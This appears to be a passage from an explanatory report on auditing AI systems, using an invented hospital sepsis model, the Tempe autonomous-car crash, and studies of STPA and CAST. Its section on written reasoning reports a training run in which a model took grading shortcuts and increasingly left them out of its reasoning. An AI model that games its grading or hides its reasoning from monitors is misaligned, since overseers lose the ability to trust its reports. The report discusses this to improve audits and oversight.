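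The hospital has so few requirements that the auditor can trace them all. A larger developer might have hundreds of links, so the auditor would need to sample them. If one link in ten is broken, a random sample of 29 has a 95% chance of including at least one broken link. If only one in a hundred is broken, the same sample will miss them all about three times in four. The auditor should therefore trace every chain that leads to death or injury and sample only the rest.

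Tracing forward from a loss shows where the chain stops too early, and tracing backward from a requirement shows whether it leads to a loss. Both start from the records, so neither will find decisions that nobody recorded. To find those, the auditor can start from the running system. For example, according to the hospital's trace table, nobody has changed the alert threshold. The auditor can check this by comparing the threshold in the software with the one the committee approved.

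### Evidence and interviews

R-1 requires the model to detect at least 90% of confirmed cases. To check the evidence for it, the auditor should get the laboratory's list of infections, the alert log and the times of the clinicians' orders, and recount the detections. Suppose four of the 90 alerts came after a clinician had already ordered a test. Under the hospital's definition these are not detections, so the result would fall to 86 of 100, with a 95% interval of about 78% to 91%. The auditor should also check whether the team chose the threshold using the same 100 infants, and whether it set the target before it saw the result.

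Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should be able to set their own measures instead of only confirming the ones a company has picked. Under R-1, for example, an alert counts as a detection even if it arrives one minute before the clinician orders a test and saves almost no time. An auditor who measured how many hours of warning the alerts gave would learn more about H-1, an infant with developing sepsis who stays untested, than one who only recounted the 90.

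The auditor uses interviews to check whether people work the way the records describe. Asking what happened last time usually reveals more than asking what the rule is. The auditor could ask the development team when it last received the laboratory's list of infections, a nurse what happened after the three most recent alerts, and the committee's chair what would make the committee withdraw the model. If the nurse says that alerts at shift changes often go unanswered, the auditor should ask why before blaming anyone, because the rule may be impossible to follow with the staff available. Nurses will also speak more freely if the report keeps them anonymous and their managers are not in the room.

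### Three findings in the hospital

R-4 is a requirement written for this audit: "The ward shall show each infant's current risk score on a screen above the cot."

| Finding | How the auditor found it | Class | Losses at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-1: H-3 has no UCA for everyday access to records | Forward from L-4 | Gap in the analysis | L-4 |
| F-2: The evidence does not establish R-1 | Inspecting the test result | Too little evidence | L-1, L-3 |
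| F-3: R-4 prevents none of the listed losses | Backward from R-4 | Requirement without a purpose | None by design; L-4 in practice |

F-1 is the finding that no UCA covers everyday access to patient records. The hospital's hazard coverage is still 100% because H-3 has one UCA, which concerns updates to the model. The auditor finds the gap by asking who could open an infant's record tonight, and who would remove that access if one of those people left. Nobody in the control structure manages this access. The hospital may still have a good records administrator whom the analysis left out, so F-1 is a finding about the analysis, and the auditor must check separately whether the records are safe.

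For R-1, the auditor should keep the trace table's entry, "not yet established", rather than write "failed". The auditor should give more weight to whether a named person accepted the system's use on incomplete evidence and set a date to review that decision. If nobody did, that is a worse fault than the shortage of cases, which the ward can do little about.

The screens in R-4 work, and their test report is on file. But R-4 has no link to a UCA, or to a hazard through a loss scenario, which would also have been acceptable. When the auditor asks who wanted the screens, the development team explains that they came with the supplier's standard package. Visitors to other infants can read the screens, so R-4 contributes to H-3. Before the hospital removes them, it should ask the people who use them. Parents might say that the score helps them take part in decisions. In that case, the screens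 serve a value missing from the list of losses, and the hospital has to weigh that value against privacy.

The hospital should deal with F-2 first because it concerns L-1, death or injury, even though R-1 is the best-documented requirement. Each finding also needs a condition under which it lapses. Brundage and colleagues recommend stating the assumptions behind each audit conclusion and having the conclusion expire automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. The conclusion about R-1 would lapse as soon as the team retrained the model.

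### Turning the chain into an assurance case

The auditor's findings alone don't settle whether the hospital should use the model. Somebody has to argue the question in an assurance case, which is called a safety case when it is about safety. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other industries have since adopted them. Engineers often draw these cases in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that breaks claims into narrower claims, states the argument linking them, and ends each branch in evidence.

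For the hospital, part of the case might look like this:

- Main claim: the model is acceptably safe to use on this ward for the next six months.
- Argument: the hospital has found the hazards and controls each one.
- Narrower claim: the hospital keeps H-1 acceptably rare.
- Argument: the model detects most cases, and clinicians still order tests on their own judgement.
- Evidence: the test of R-1, and a count of tests that clinicians ordered without an alert.

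The chain supplies much of the safety case. Hazards become narrower claims, requirements become more detailed ones, and test results become evidence. The chain doesn't supply the reasoning that connects them. The link from R-1 to its test shows that the test is about R-1, but the safety case also needs a reason to believe that the test is good enough. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published case in which the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence supports it.

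An argument can have every link in place and still be wrong. Suppose the ward had 40 more infants with sepsis whom clinicians treated on suspicion, without laboratory confirmation, and the model sent alerts in time for only 20 of them. The test of R-1 counts only confirmed cases, so it omits all 40. With them included, the model detected 110 of 140 cases, or 79%. The trace table is accurate except for the assumption that the laboratory confirms nearly all cases, and an auditor who only follows links will not test that assumption.

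*E-LENS* has a similar weakness. Its assurance case for explanations is a diagram that users can follow to confirm that "all ethical hazards are mitigated". But a system that meets its requirements can still give wrong explanations, so anyone who relied on the diagram could wrongly conclude that the hazards are mitigated.

Feakins and colleagues also object to safety cases that rest mostly on tests just before release. They point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because they don't crash in tests. Their example safety case, for a frontier model, covers two dangers, deceptive alignment (a model that only appears to share its developers' aims) and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It divides the controls for each into those applied during development, at deployment and afterwards. This is a better structure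 than a list of tests. But much of the evidence is placeholders, such as an "X%" decrease in harmful outputs, and the example includes no rule for how large X has to be. Someone would have to choose and defend that number, as the hospital's committee had to with its 90%.

### An audit from outside

Most people who want to audit an AI company have no access to its records. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* shows how much they can learn from public documents. Alongside STPA, the researchers used Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), a related method for examining a system from only a description of how people intend to run it. AI developers publish no single description of this kind, so the researchers wrote one for a generic frontier developer, using the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reports on particular models, and legislation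 in California and the EU.

They designed the analysis in two passes. In the first, they turned the description into a control structure with 15 controllers and 21 control relationships, and worked out what else it would need to be coherent. They labelled each element as stated, implied or absent. This gave them about 50 items on completeness and consistency. In the second pass, they would compare the resulting requirements with outside evidence, such as research, investigative journalism and whistleblowers' accounts. They would mark each requirement as "evidenced", "violated" or "unknown", and turn every "unknown" into a request for disclosure.

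The published record turned out to be fairly detailed about technical controls and much thinner about who is in charge of them. Four control actions had no named owner:

- maintaining the policy on which internal resources a model may access;
- assessing catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of models, and writing the summaries that California requires;
- pausing or restricting a model when confidence in it drops;
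- reporting safety incidents to the regulator.

The researchers acknowledge that owners may exist inside the companies. They still count the omission as a finding, especially for the risk assessments and summaries, because these are legal duties that outsiders should be able to verify. Similarly, for several technical controls, the documents describe the mechanism that enforces a rule but not who writes the rule or keeps it up to date.

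An executive safety officer can expand deployment by authorising temporary internal use of a model before a full audit is complete, but the researchers found no named counterpart with authority to contract it. This finding is somewhat overstated, because their own table also lets the officer "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment as part of decisions about scaling. A narrower but still worrying gap remains, since the documents mention a power to pause or restrict a model already in use but don't name anyone who holds it. The table also lists no feedback for either of the officer's decisions, so a reader can't tell how the officer would learn that one of them had been a mistake.

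The hospital has a similar gap. Its committee approves updates, and UCA-16 (approval continues after reports of missed cases) presupposes that the committee can withdraw its approval. But the committee meets once a month, and nobody in the control structure can switch the model off between meetings. An auditor could find this gap in a few minutes from the diagram alone by checking who can revoke each permission.

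The second pass is much less complete. The appendices define the three verdicts and print the 21 relationships in condensed form, but the paper doesn't report any verdicts or list the 50 or so items, so readers can't tell how many items would lead to disclosure requests or whether outside evidence contradicts any of the companies' statements. So far, the work audits the content of the documents and only plans how to check it against practice.

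The generic developer, which combines several companies, may also look more complete than any real company. If only one company names the owner of a task, the generic developer has an owner for that task. Someone who repeated the first pass on a single company might well find more gaps.

Outsiders can also check a single promise. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleges that OpenAI committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and did not do so. This check traces forward from a public commitment to a public document, so it needs no inside access. It can establish that the document isn't public, but not whether the company carried out the assessment without publishing it.

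### What auditors may see and publish

An auditor needs access to the developer's internal information to settle that kind of question. Brundage and colleagues say this might include the internals of models, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. They suggest that a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

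Brundage and colleagues also propose four *AI Assurance Levels* to describe how much confidence an audit can justify. Level 1 matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company provides. At level 2, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and look at the company as a whole. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and wrote in January 2026 that levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible. In the hospital, reading the test report for R-1 would be close to level 1. Recounting the cases from the laboratory's records would justify more confidence, but auditors would still have to assume that nobody had altered those records.

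Outside evaluators' access to AI companies is now in dispute. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reported that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said they would welcome outside evaluators inside their companies, and that a letter backed by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton then set out conditions for this. The following month, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets.

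The outside audit proposes a two-tier system that might help. Developers would publish aggregated or redacted indicators in their safety reports and give the full operational data in confidence to a designated auditor, such as a national AI safety institute or a contracted third party. The data would include, for example, how much AI-written code the company's human reviewers have to handle and how many exceptions to its permission rules have accumulated, which would show whether controls keep up over time. A published framework can't show this, because it describes only how the company designed the controls.

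The hospital needs two tiers because it can't publish infants' records. It could publish the detection rate with its interval, the number of open findings for each loss, and the names of the responsible bodies, while the auditor sees the individual cases.

If the developer writes the public summary, it can leave out an embarrassing finding and call it a trade secret. It would be safer for the auditor to write the summary, let the developer request specific deletions, and note in the text each deletion it agreed to. Brundage and colleagues propose giving companies a structured opportunity to correct factual errors, but no influence over the conclusions.

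The newest commitments leave most of this unspecified. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. The companies also promised to have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls by 31 January 2027, a month after the hiring deadline. An auditor who starts on time may therefore have no agreed standard to check those controls against. That auditor could spend the month examining the losses, since this requires no technical standard.

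### Whether audits reward paperwork

Auditors mostly read documents, so companies have a reason to produce good documents whether or not their products are safe. This applies especially to a trace chain, which consists of documents. R-4 would have passed any audit that checked only whether each requirement had a test.

Designs for AI audits have relied on documents for years. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, a 2020 paper by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, proposed a framework for internal audits in which each stage produces documents that together form the audit report. Auditors judge the company's decisions against its own principles. Internal auditors can step in while a design is still easy to change, an advantage over outsiders who arrive at the end. But they work for the company they are judging, and its principles may omit subjects it would rather not discuss.

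Feakins and colleagues call the same problem in safety cases "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a decision already made. They discuss a critic, Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases distort people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. They reply that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risks throughout development. A proper one does, but Greenblatt is worried about the kind that companies are likely to write under pressure to release a product.

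One possible remedy is for a second team to argue that the system is dangerous, which some researchers call a "risk case". Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the British Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. Neither point is a strong reason against asking somebody to attack the developer's argument. In the hospital, a physician with a week to build the case against the model would probably think of the infants whose cases the laboratory never confirmed.

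Auditors also need to be independent, since one who depends on a developer for future work has a reason to accept neat files without checking further. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits could become a checkbox exercise. They want auditors to disclose financial ties and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry. They also want standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a body to oversee auditors, modelled on the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States. Several members of the group work for organisations that test models or certify products and could gain from more auditing, but the proposals would restrict those organisations too.

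Better rules won't help much if auditors lack good tests. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Auditors should therefore say which claims nobody can currently test. A report that marks half of a developer's claims as "unknown" is more useful to a regulator than one that passes them all.

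Auditors can also discourage empty paperwork by asking for evidence that is hard to fake. They can ask the hospital to switch the model off while they watch, or to rerun a test on cases the auditors choose. They can ask for an example of a decision that the analysis changed. The hospital's analysts concluded that the model must not learn from measurements that clinicians take only when they already suspect sepsis. If the training data for model 1.0 still contain those measurements, the analysis changed the documents but not the model.

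## Retracing one AI decision or accident

Suppose an infant on the ward develops sepsis one night in September and the model sends no alert. A physician orders a test nine hours later, and the infant survives with a lasting injury. The investigator must explain one output, a risk score of 0.41, which was below the alert threshold of 0.45. An audit of the whole hospital would instead sample the chain. The case is invented, like the hospital's other records.

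### What the log has to contain

Nobody will remember an alert that was never issued, so the log has to include scores below the alert threshold. Scoring 20 cots once an hour produces about 175,000 short records a year, which is very little data.

| Field | Entry for this case | What the investigator can connect it to |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 September, 02:10 | The infant's medical record |
| Input | Heart rate, breathing and laboratory values, as the model received them | Loss scenarios about the model's data |
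| Model version | 1.0 | The test result for R-1 |
| Score and output | 0.41; no alert | UCA-1 |
| Threshold | 0.45 (setting 3) | The approval that R-2 requires |
| Human action | Physician orders a test at 11:20 | UCA-7 |
| Requirements in force | R-1, version 1; R-2, version 2 | The trace table as it stood that night |

The hospital stores the reasons for the threshold once, under the setting number, with the author, date and approval, so the software doesn't have to repeat them in every record. The log also needs the version of each requirement, because the hospital may well rewrite R-2 after the accident, and it would be unfair to judge an earlier decision by the new rule.

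*Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021) gives similar advice to US national security agencies. It recommends logging how operators use a system and who signed off on each piece of its decision logic. It also warns that attackers could use access to an audit trail to learn how an algorithm works. For the hospital, the bigger danger is probably that the log is another copy of patients' data, so it contributes to H-3 and needs its own access rules.

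The human action field is the hardest to fill because the software can record a physician's order, but not what a nurse noticed and decided to ignore. If the hospital kept the screens above the cots, anyone standing nearby could have seen the 0.41, so the investigator has to ask the nurses what they thought it meant.

### From the score back to the losses

The missing alert is an instance of UCA-1, which requirement R-1 addresses. R-1 lets the model miss one case in ten, so a single miss doesn't violate it. An investigator who stopped here could conclude that the miss was unlucky but permitted, and close the investigation.

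According to the record of settings, the threshold was 0.35 until 3 June, and a score of 0.41 would have set off an alert. The investigator therefore considers UCA-2, setting the threshold so high that developing cases score below it. UCA-2 leads to H-1, in which an infant with developing sepsis stays untested, and H-1 leads to L-1, death or injury.

R-2, the requirement against UCA-2, allows the development team to change the threshold only after the team has measured R-1 again and the committee has then approved the change. Nobody measured R-1 again, and the committee approved the new threshold only on 17 June, two weeks after the team had started using it.

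With stored scores, the measurement would have taken an afternoon. Suppose 9 of the 90 infants the model had detected at 0.35 did not reach 0.45 before a clinician ordered a test. The result would have been 81 detections in 100 cases, with a 95% interval of about 72% to 87%. The whole interval is below 90%, so the team would have had good evidence that the model no longer met R-1. The committee could still have approved the change without violating R-2, which requires a measurement but sets no minimum result.

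The team said it changed the threshold because nurses were spending too much time on false alarms. Suppose the new threshold prevented 25 false alarms a month, each taking 20 minutes of staff time, which saves 100 hours a year. On a ward with 20 confirmed cases a year, a fall in the detection rate from 90% to 81% means about two more missed cases a year. Knowingly or not, the team and the committee traded injury to infants (L-1) for staff time (L-2).

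They might reply that false alarms can injure infants too, through needless treatment (H-2) or overlooked alerts (UCA-5). That is fair, and the new threshold might have been the better choice. But only the nurses' time appears in the record, and nobody estimated the other effects. Horvitz and colleagues, who also use a medical example, argue that choosing a threshold is a value judgement, and recommend documenting which rates of missed cases and false alarms are acceptable. With such a document, the investigator could at least have seen which rates the committee believed it was accepting.

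The chain can't show whether an alert at 02:10 would have prevented the injury. That depends on how fast the infection was developing and what a physician would have done, so medical experts would have to judge it.

### CAST and the search for someone to blame

Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST) is a method of accident analysis designed to take investigators beyond easy stopping points, such as the leader of the development team, who changed the threshold without approval. It is based on STAMP, the theory of accidents that also underlies STPA, and Leveson published a handbook for it in 2019.

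Investigators first establish what happened and which hazard and loss it involved. They draw the control structure as it was at the time. For each controller, they record what it did or failed to do, the circumstances, and any errors in its model of the situation. They then look for causes that affected several controllers, such as missing feedback, and recommend changes.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* lists four traps for investigators: looking for a single root cause, hindsight bias, a narrow view of human error, and a focus on blame. Investigators who expect one root cause usually settle on an operator's mistake or a technical failure. They fix that but not the process that led to it, so the same accident happens again.

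Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge a decision by an outcome that nobody knew when it was made. To guard against it, CAST investigators ask why each action made sense to the person who took it. In June, the leader of the development team had many complaints about false alarms. The laboratory's list of confirmed infections had stopped arriving in April, so the leader knew of no missed cases. The hospital had also amended R-2 to let the team lower the threshold at once and seek approval afterwards, and the leader thought the amendment applied to any change.

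The analysts had foreseen much of this in their loss scenario for UCA-2 and recorded the laboratory's list as the main assumption behind R-2. Nobody was responsible for noticing when the list stopped. If the hospital only dismissed the leader, the next leader would have the same complaints and the same missing list. The National Academies, which advise the US government, similarly warn that process safety investigations that only assign blame produce ineffective recommendations and miss opportunities to prevent a repeat.

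A better recommendation would become a new requirement with its own links: "The software shall reject a higher threshold until the file contains a new measurement of R-1 and a later approval by the committee [UCA-2]." Someone also has to make sure the recommendation is carried out. In Palyok (2024), a set of slides on using CAST in practice, the business owns the recommendations and safety engineers track their status, so the people responsible for the work are not the only ones reporting on it.

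The evidence that CAST finds more than other methods is encouraging but thin. For *Investigation of the Use of Causal Analysis Based on System Theory (CAST)* (2021), Thomas, Birla and colleagues taught the method to staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Small groups applied it to two real events and compared their results with the official investigations. The participants reported that the official investigations had missed most of their findings, including the reasons for unsafe human behaviour and some mistaken engineering assumptions. Everyone surveyed said the agency would benefit from CAST. However, Thomas also co-wrote the STPA handbook, an expert guided the groups, and the study did not measure hindsight bias. A longer list of causes is also an improvement only if the extra causes are real, and nobody independent checked whether they were.

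### The death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the car. An operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, was able to reconstruct the software's decisions from the car's log:

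| Seconds before impact | What the log shows |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Software detects a vehicle, not on the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, not moving |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then several switches between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, not moving; a moment later, travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
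| 1.2 | Bicycle in the car's path; software suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Warning sounds; software plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Operator takes the steering wheel |

Every time the software changed its classification of the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

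The company told the NTSB that it suppressed braking because a false alarm could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The hospital's threshold involves much the same trade-off. After the one-second pause, the software was designed to brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not just to make the impact less severe. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h). The company later removed the pause and reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph instead of 45, so this doesn't show that its original worry was unfounded.

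Several other safeguards were missing. The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking, but it was off during tests, partly because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's. In Volvo's simulations, this system alone prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber had also stopped putting a second operator in each car about five months before the crash.

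The remaining operator was streaming a television show on a phone and spent 34% of the driving time looking down. She told investigators she had been using the tablet for recording unusual events, but the tablet's data showed no such activity. The company banned phones and pointed cameras at its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and the company's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. That ranking looks a little like the single root cause that CAST is meant to avoid, especially since the NTSB says in the same report that humans are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. The six recommendations are broader and are addressed to regulators, the state of Arizona, an association of vehicle administrators and the company, not to the operator.

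The investigators were also careful to avoid hindsight bias. The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the car was then leaving a curve, and they accepted that even an attentive driver might not have seen her yet. They concluded that such a driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the collision.

### Requirements that failed and requirements nobody wrote

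Once investigators know which decisions contributed to an accident, they can compare each one with the requirements in force at the time. The remedy depends on whether the decision met those requirements.

| Finding | In the hospital | In Tempe | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone broke a requirement | The team raised the threshold without a measurement or prior approval | The operator used a phone | Find out why, and check compliance |
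| Everyone kept to a requirement and it didn't help | Clinicians examined infants promptly after alerts, but this infant had none | The software suppressed braking, as designed | Change the requirement |
| Nobody had written a requirement | The team did not tell clinicians that fewer infants would set off alerts | The software made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk | Write one, and look for similar gaps |

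If investigators assume that every accident comes from violating a requirement, they will recommend more training and stricter supervision. After the Tempe crash, those changes alone would have left the car unable to predict the path of the next person who crossed outside a crosswalk.

A requirement may be missing even though somebody knew about the danger. The hospital's analysts had listed the failure to tell clinicians as UCA-13, but never wrote a requirement for it. Uber's operators routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and the company trained them for this with motorised dummies. As with the Mars Polar Lander, one group knew about a danger that the software's design did not reflect. An investigator with a trace chain can see at which step such knowledge was lost. The NTSB had no chain to follow because Uber had no formal safety plan, and it relied on what the company said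 after the crash to explain the braking pause. A rationale dated before the crash would have been better evidence, since nobody could have written it with the accident in mind.

### Why the threshold was 0.45 and why the score was 0.41

The hospital's chain shows who chose the 0.45 threshold, why, and which requirement they broke. It does not explain why the model gave this infant a score of 0.41. Similarly, the Tempe log shows that the software kept switching between "vehicle" and "unknown object", but not what in the sensor data made it switch.

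How much this matters depends on the type of model. Rismani and colleagues contrast interpretable linear models, such as the one for sepsis, with opaque generative ones. A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so an investigator with the logged inputs can calculate what each one contributed. Suppose a steady heart rate lowered the infant's score by 0.06. Without that contribution the score would have been 0.47, and the model would have sent an alert even at the new threshold. But the investigator can't tell from this calculation whether the infant's heart rate really was steady or a lead had come loose, and has to ask the nurse or inspect the monitor to find out.

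A large language model has far too many weights for this kind of calculation to explain much. Many such models write out their reasoning before they answer, but using that text as the explanation is risky. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that shows why. A penalty for taking shortcuts, which are ways to earn a good grade without properly doing the task, was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning.

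*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

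This was one small run, and the model was not part of any product. But even at the start, the model left about one in nine of its shortcuts unmentioned. An investigator can therefore use written reasoning as a lead, because a model that describes a shortcut has often taken it. If the reasoning mentions no shortcut, the model may still have taken one. A better test is to rerun the same version with one part of the input changed and see whether the output changes. This is possible only if the developer has kept that version, its settings and the full input.

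### What the infant's parents can ask for

EU law gives people some rights to an explanation, but they fit this case poorly. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the parents can ask on the infant's behalf for a copy of the personal data that the hospital holds. This should include the score of 0.41 but may not include the threshold, which is a system setting rather than information about their child.

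The GDPR also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of a decision if a computer made it alone and it affects them significantly. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. In 2025 it ruled that a person refused a mobile phone contract could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula was not enough. The hospital would argue that its clinicians decide whom to test. The parents could reply that the clinicians had come to rely on the alerts, though it isn't clear that a court would agree.

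Article 86 of the AI Act lets someone significantly harmed by an AI-assisted decision ask the deployer what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. But the right covers only some of the uses listed in Annex III. A person refused welfare benefits by an authority that relied on a high-risk system could use it. The infant's parents probably could not, because a sepsis model would be high-risk as a medical device under Annex I.

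The parents are most likely to ask why the hospital made its alarm less sensitive, and none of these rights clearly covers that question. The chain contains the answer, and the hospital could choose to give it to them. If it refused, they might have more success in court. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Once an injured person has presented a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include the trace records for the threshold. Some manufacturers may react by recording fewer reasons, which would avoid creating embarrassing documents but leave them with little evidence that they had taken care.

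## How reliably the analysis finds the hazards that matter

The investigator could connect the infant's missed alert to the alert threshold only because the hospital's analysts had listed an overly high threshold as UCA-2. Even a complete set of links covers only the hazards that analysts have found, so it matters whether STPA finds more of them than other methods do.

Leveson and Thomas write that STPA found more causes than the older methods in every comparison, missed none that those methods found, and took much less time and money. In some cases the system had already had an accident that the analysts didn't know about, and only STPA found the cause. This is a better test than comparing lists of causes, because the accident proves that the danger was real. But Leveson and Thomas deliberately left references out of their handbook and point only to presentations at MIT workshops, so readers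 can't easily check how many such tests there were or how often STPA failed one.

Published comparisons give the claim some support. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) describes one on a Japanese cargo spacecraft. STPA found all the causes that the older methods had found, plus others in the craft's software and in how its systems fit together. Another comparison found 19 safety requirements missing from the official analysis of a procedure for changing altitude over the ocean. Leveson co-wrote both comparisons. Sulaman and colleagues observe that the people who compared STPA with methods such as failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) had invented STPA or helped develop it.

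### Comparisons by other researchers

Sulaman and colleagues compared STPA with FMEA on a system that warns a driver of an obstacle ahead and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. Sulaman had already analysed the system with STPA for an earlier study. Beer, who had 20 years of industry experience, then applied FMEA using the same documents, without looking at the STPA results. Nobody had a true list of hazards, so they could only compare the two analysts' lists with each other. Most of the items they call hazards are closer to unsafe control actions, such as a missing brake signal.

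STPA found 22 hazards and FMEA found 21, for a total of 30 different hazards. In the paper's text, 13 hazards are common to both methods and 9 are unique to STPA, but in its table both numbers are 11. The counts differ because two of the STPA hazards each match two narrower FMEA hazards. If each pair of FMEA hazards is counted as one, STPA found 22 of the 30 (73%) and FMEA found 19 (63%).

The eight hazards that only FMEA found are evidence against the claim that STPA finds everything. Beer gave one of them, a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking, the highest risk score in the analysis. Another was an attacker posing as one of the system's measuring devices. STPA explained hazards better, because the causes it identified were more detailed and more often included delayed or missing signals. The two analyses took about the same time, although the researchers estimated this only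 afterwards.

This was arguably not a very good STPA. Neither analyst found a hazard involving human error, which Sulaman and colleagues attribute to the small role of people in the system. But the driver receives the warning and can take over the braking, so a control structure drawn as the handbook recommends would include the driver as a controller. A more experienced analyst might have found some of the eight missing hazards. If so, the result depends on the analyst as well as the method, and an organisation trying STPA for the first time should expect results closer to Sulaman's than to Leveson's.

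In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) reduced the influence of individual analysts by dividing 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group used STPA, FMEA and fault trees once, each time on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes, and a device that warns pilots of nearby aircraft. The students had two hours of training in each method and two hours to apply it.

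| Method | Average share of all requirements reported | Average share of kinds of requirement covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first of these measures "recall", which suggests a share of the requirements that the students should have found. But the three shares add up to 100%, which would happen only if no two methods produced the same requirement or if the researchers counted shared requirements more than once. So the measure shows which method produced the most requirements, but not whether STPA found the ones that the other methods found. It also counts a trivial requirement the same as one that could save a life.

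The second measure is more informative. STPA missed 30% of the kinds of requirement, such as those dealing with missing inputs or wrong outputs. The averages don't show whether another method found the kinds it missed on the same system.

STPA was also the slowest method, at least for beginners. By these averages, it still produced about 10% more requirements per minute than FMEA, and the groups using it came close to the two-hour limit, so they might have found more with extra time. The differences in output are statistically significant but are based on only three results per method. Abdulkhaleq also develops extensions of STPA, which makes the unfavorable finding about its speed more credible.

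Other comparisons mostly favour STPA but don't show that it can replace all other methods. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* favours it over functional hazard analysis, which examines what happens when each of a system's functions fails. *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security* summarises several more comparisons. Two studies of autonomous ships concluded that STPA covers the most important hazards. A study of mobile robots found it better than bowtie diagrams, which show an event's causes on one side and its consequences on the other, but still recommended using both. A fourth study applied STPA and three other methods to automatic car brakes and found advantages and disadvantages in each.

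STPA seems a good choice for a team that can use only one method, particularly for software. The independent studies don't support the claims that it finds every hazard or that it costs less. For a system that could kill people, a second method is probably worth the extra days of work.

### Whether different analysts find the same hazards

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* acknowledges that other analysts working from the same sources would plausibly have drawn different control structures and found different hazards. It describes this as a standard property of qualitative methods, which it says are designed to make judgements auditable rather than eliminate them. The strength of this defence depends partly on how much analysts differ.

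An analyst who repeats an analysis may get different results. In *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022) tested how consistent analysts' results were when they repeated an analysis and how well those results matched an external standard. STPA identified more risks than the two other methods in the study, but its consistency and accuracy were only weak to moderate, and the other two did no better.

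The closest evidence on agreement between people concerns CAST, an accident analysis method based on the same theory as STPA. In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023), 30 safety professionals analysed the Tempe crash twice, four weeks apart, and the researchers compared the second analyses of ten of them. Agreement was again weak to moderate, though significantly better than for two rival methods. The participants had only an hour for each analysis, but the researchers gave them the control structure and a list of 17 contributory factors, so they only had to decide where each factor belonged. People doing an STPA would probably agree less, because they have to draw the control structure and think of the hazards themselves.

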